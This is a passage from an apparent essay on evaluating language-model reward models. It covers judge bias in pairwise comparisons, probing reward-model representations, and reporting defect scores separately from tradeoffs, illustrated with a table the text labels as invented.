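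The results also depend on the judge's priorities. The judge, Claude, was given a list of seven qualities, including concision and depth, and instructed to look for the best balance between information and readability. In one example, two answers both explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs. Claude chose the fuller answer and a Skywork model chose the shorter one. Luo and colleagues describe this as a length bias, but a reader in a hurry might also prefer the shorter answer. Claude agreed with the majority verdict of three language researchers on 94.5% of a set of 200 pairs. That agreement is reassuring, but three researchers are too few to represent the range of human priorities.

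Luo and colleagues recognise that the judge may be unable to name a better response, and note that such pairs contribute less to a ranking. But they required the judge to answer 1 or 2, so the results don't show how often this happened. Such pairs are some of the most useful for studying tradeoffs, because they can reveal that two reward models have opposite priorities where there is no reason to call either model wrong. The judge should be allowed to call two responses incomparable.

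Before anyone votes, the tester should check each contested pair against the flaw list. If one response is strictly worse and the models pick different winners, one of the models has made a mistake, and the pair belongs in the defect results. If each response is better in some way, the pair should go to a group of people, and the tester should report their votes in full.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents MRMBench, which helps to explain such disagreements by testing what information a reward model contains. The researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the model's internal representation of each response. No reward model ranked high on all six. In the version with two labels per quality, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 90.9% on harmlessness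 and 72.6% on correctness. The smaller RM-Gemma-2B reached only 54.5% on harmlessness but 74.5% on correctness.

Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and they may have done so just by always choosing the more common label. Wang and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between the probe results and the policies' win rates on each quality. But the ten differed mainly in base model and amount of training data, so all their abilities may have improved together.

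A probe can't measure a tradeoff. X and Y could both contain perfect information about jargon and length, so a probe could detect both flaws perfectly in each model, even though the models give them opposite weights. Probes are more useful when a model weighs the flaws inconsistently. If a probe can't detect jargon, the model may not represent it well enough to weigh it consistently.

### A report in two parts

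The results belong in two parts, a defect score and a description of the tradeoffs. The invented example below shows results for one reward model, using 100 independent pairs for each flaw and 95% confidence intervals for the defect scores.

| Part | What the tester measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Jargon added | 97 of 100 right (92–99%) |
| Defects | Word limit exceeded | 94 of 100 right (88–97%) |
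| Defects | Factual error added | 81 of 100 right (72–87%) |
| Tradeoffs | Extra words equal to one use of jargon | 25 (middle half of teachers: 10–40) |
| Tradeoffs | Predicted votes on B and D | within about 10 points of the teachers' votes after rescaling |
| Tradeoffs | Publisher's rule that errors outweigh all other flaws | followed in 28 of 40 conflicting pairs |
| Tradeoffs | Incomparable pairs on which a rival model chose differently | 24, with no clear human preference on 9 |

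In the first part, everyone who accepts the flaw list would agree that a higher number is better. In the second, a result is good or bad only relative to a particular group of people or a particular rule, so the report should name that group or rule, along with the prompts and the number of people who voted.

Averaging the scores from the two parts would hide mistakes on dominance pairs, where one response is strictly worse. Suppose one reward model gets 95% of these pairs right and agrees with an editor on 60% of incomparable pairs, while another gets 80% and 75%. Both average 77.5%, but the second makes four times as many mistakes on dominance pairs. A weighted average wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to decide how many of those mistakes are as bad as one disagreement with the editor about priorities.

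Developers can first set a minimum score for each flaw, then use the tradeoff results to choose among the reward models that pass. If they retrain a model, testers should repeat both parts of the test. When Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 contested pairs, its overall RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score for keeping to the question fell from 64.2% to 58.8%.
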